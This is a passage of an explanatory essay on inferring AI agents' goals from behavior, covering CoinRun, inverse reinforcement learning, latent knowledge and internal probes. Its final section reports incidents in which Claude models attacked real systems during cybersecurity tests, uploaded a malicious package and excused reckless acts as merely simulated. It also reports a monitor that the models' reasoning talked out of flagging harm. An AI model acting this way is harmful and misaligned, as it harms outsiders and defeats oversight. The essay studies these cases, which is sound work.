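The calculation also treats the trials as independent once the explanation is known. A frozen agent that always picks its most probable action does the same thing every time it plays a given level, so the experimenter needs a hundred different levels, because a hundred repetitions of one level provide no more evidence than a single trial.

Langosco and colleagues apply the same rule to a whole space of reward functions:

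P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

A common approach assumes that the probability of a path given a goal grows exponentially with the reward the path would earn under that goal. It is generally hard to choose useful starting probabilities for the goals themselves.

### Many goals fit the same choices

Any finite set of choices fits many goals. In CoinRun, a test with a wall that the agent could pass through ruled out the goal "reach the wall", but someone could propose another goal that also fits the result.

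Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from behavior, distinguish two sources of this ambiguity. Some reward functions lead to the same choices in every environment, as when one doubles every reward in another, so an observer doesn't need to tell them apart. Others fit all the behavior observed so far but would lead to different choices elsewhere. These differences matter, and new tests can reveal them. Arghal and colleagues point out that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent chooses optimally and generalizes perfectly, and the experimenter can design new environments for it. They consider these strong assumptions unlikely to hold for language models.

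*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the related problem that a coarse goal and a more detailed one can both describe the same behavior. An agent that goes to the right-hand end might be trying to reach that end, or to reach the lowest platform there. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

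An experimenter can learn something from a conflict test even if the agent's choices fit more than one description of its goal. If the agent favors the end of the level over the coin, then "the end" fits its choices better than "the coin" does. That description also predicts that the agent will skip coins in levels it has not yet played, which could turn out to be wrong. The difference between "the end" and "the lowest platform at the end" matters only if the designers care about a situation in which the two predict different choices, and they can then test that situation.

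### Different beliefs behind the same behavior

A choice depends on beliefs as well as goals, so an agent's behavior may be hard to predict even if its goal is known. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can predict. They assume that an agent picks the action its internal world model predicts will turn out best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment. The observer has seen all the training behavior and has to predict what the agent will do after the environment changes.

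In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The patients belong to five equally common types, which the observer can't see. Two types naturally have blood pressure at a particular level, and the other three don't. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at that level. The table shows the share of patients who get a good outcome according to two world models.

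| Situation | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A 40%, B 60% | A 40%, B 60% |
| Second drug sets everyone's blood pressure | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens in training. They also make the same predictions about the two types of patient who naturally have this blood pressure, but different ones about the other three types, whom the AI has never seen at that level. An AI with the first model should choose B for the new patients and one with the second should choose A, even though both have the goal of patients doing well.

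The observer can rule out A only if B is better under every model that fits the data. In this example, the smallest advantage that B could have is:

P(this blood pressure and a good outcome with B) + P(this blood pressure and a bad outcome with A) − 1

This comes to 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Since it is below zero, B might be worse than A, and the observer can't rule out A. If instead 90% of the training patients had this blood pressure, and B worked for all of them and A for none, the smallest advantage would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and the observer could rule out A. Predictions are safer when the change produces situations that were already common in training.

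Other results by Bellot and colleagues are less encouraging. If the agent knows that something has changed but the observer can't specify how, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much training data there is. Predictions also get weaker if the agent may have learned a proxy. If the proxy counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good, the guaranteed minimum for B falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about the proxy, the minimum falls to −1, so the training data don't help the observer predict the choice.

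These limits apply to predictions about situations the observer has not tested. A conflict test puts the agent in such a situation and records what it does. Bellot and colleagues also prove that predictions improve when an agent is known to understand several environments, which gives experimenters a reason to test in more than one. However, testing one new situation doesn't remove the uncertainty about the next. The agent's choice may also reflect a belief rather than a goal, as when it runs to the end because it expects a coin there.

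An experimenter can measure some agents' beliefs separately from their goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent accepts goals as input and achieves them competently enough, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment. The proof uses a series of choices that work like bets. For example, the agent can press a left button, which succeeds if a door then opens at most k times in ten attempts, or a right button, which succeeds if the door opens more than k times. An agent that acts as if the door opens 70% of the time should press right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. Once the experimenter knows what the agent expects, they can more easily design a test in which the candidate goals call for different choices given those expectations. This way of measuring beliefs would not work on the CoinRun agent, because it has no way to receive a new goal.

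In some conflict tests, the experimenter can't tell which candidate goal the agent chose. A system that answers questions might report what it believes, or it might give whatever answer human evaluators would mark as correct. These answers are the same whenever the evaluators are right. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. One of their examples is a weather system asked about sunshine, which its developers have not measured. To tell the two kinds of system apart, an experimenter needs a question that the evaluators would get wrong, and must know the right answer, which requires information that the evaluators lack. The theorem doesn't show that honest systems are rare.

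### Flexibility tests that don't agree

Another objection comes from animal research, where tests of the same supposed ability often give unrelated results. In *No Evidence for Cross-Contextual Consistency in Spatial Cognition or Behavioral Flexibility*, Troisi, Cooke and colleagues (2021) gave wild great tits a reversal test with four feeders in a room and the cylinder task in their home cages. Among the 25 birds that completed both, the rank correlation between the scores was 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

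Earlier studies of song sparrows, New Zealand robins and pheasants also found no link between performance on detour and reversal tests, but a study of Australian magpies did. A moderate correlation could go undetected in a sample as small as 25 birds. The tests also differed in whether the birds could see the food. The worm in the cylinder was visible and the seeds in the feeders were not, so Troisi and colleagues suggest that motivation may have mattered more in the detour test.

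The time each grackle took to switch was fairly stable across the colored tubes and the puzzle boxes, although reversal training had mixed effects on performance with the boxes.

These results are a good reason not to average several tests into a single flexibility score. They are a weaker objection to inferring a goal, because that inference doesn't assume that the tests measure one trait. In the CoinRun battery, an agent with a distorted goal should pass the capability control but ignore the coin in the conflict trial, so its results should differ between the two. The bird studies do show why the capability control has to use the same jumps as the conflict trial, since skill with one apparatus may not predict much about skill with another.

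### What internal representations add

Because behavior alone leaves an agent's beliefs uncertain, researchers have also looked inside the network. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B as the model moved through text grids. The probes recovered a coarse map showing the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and they also recovered plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned about a move, its activity contained less information about the layout and longer plans and more about the next action.

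This kind of evidence helps most with the third premise. If a probe shows that the model represents the goal on the wrong square, a move that looks like a mistake may be the correct one for reaching that square. In CoinRun, if a probe could read the coin's position wherever the coin appeared, it would be less likely that the agent had failed to detect the coin.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose. Testing that requires altering the information and seeing whether the choice changes. Finding the goal square on the model's map also doesn't show that the model is pursuing it, since the prompt had marked that square as the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that looking inside a network doesn't settle whether a coarse or a detailed goal describes it better.

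CoinRun shows how evidence from inside an agent can point to the wrong goal. The training method used an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated the reward still to come. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different parts of the levels. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going past it. Relying on the critic would have led to the conclusion that the agent was pursuing the wall, but its choices favored moving right.

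### Claude models that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that four of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a secret belonging to a fictional company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The accident resembled a conflict test between two candidate goals, completing the exercise and completing it without harming outsiders. In a real simulation, both goals lead to the same behavior because there are no outsiders to harm. Anthropic could partly check this premise by searching its training records. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Claude Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, and in those episodes the surroundings were in fact simulated.

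The main dispute is over whether the models noticed the change. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief that the real systems were part of the simulation, largely because the models had written this in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

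The new evidence was strongest for Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted evidence as coming from real systems in only 1% of its actions. It was evidently able to recognize the signs, but that doesn't prove it did so then.

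Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, with altered evidence. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. When Anthropic added an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

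Neither of the original candidate goals fits these results well. A model whose only goal was to complete the exercise should have ignored the explicit statement, while one whose goal was to avoid any serious risk to outsiders should have stopped at the earlier signs. A more detailed candidate, "complete the exercise unless the harm is certain", fits better.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a company that it recognized as real but assumed was part of the exercise. When given more evidence that the company was real, the model still acted against it in 67% of replays, down from 69%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's choice apparently depended on whether it thought it had permission, so a test that varied only the evidence that the company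 was real would have missed the cause.

The fourth premise failed in at least one case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise when its target became unreachable, but the command to quit didn't work, even after seven more tries. The fact that it continued was therefore weak evidence of what it preferred. An internal research model had no command to quit. When Anthropic replayed the point at which that model's target disappeared and offered it a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns.

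The models' earlier actions also influenced their later ones. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came right before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since the reminder. The replays began partway through transcripts that already contained questionable actions, so they may overstate how often a model would behave this way if it started fresh.

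Mythos 5's actions were more informative than its internal activity, which added little evidence. A tool that turns a network's activity into written descriptions produced signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called it simulated. Such tools can invent things, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak. An automated monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

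Anthropic was investigating its own models and relied heavily on other language models to classify the transcripts. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to test more models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way, which it was. If a model correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt, the goal of completing the exercise and the goal of avoiding harm again lead to the same behavior. A more convincing simulation would make the test more informative, but the experimenter would still have to show that the model believed it.
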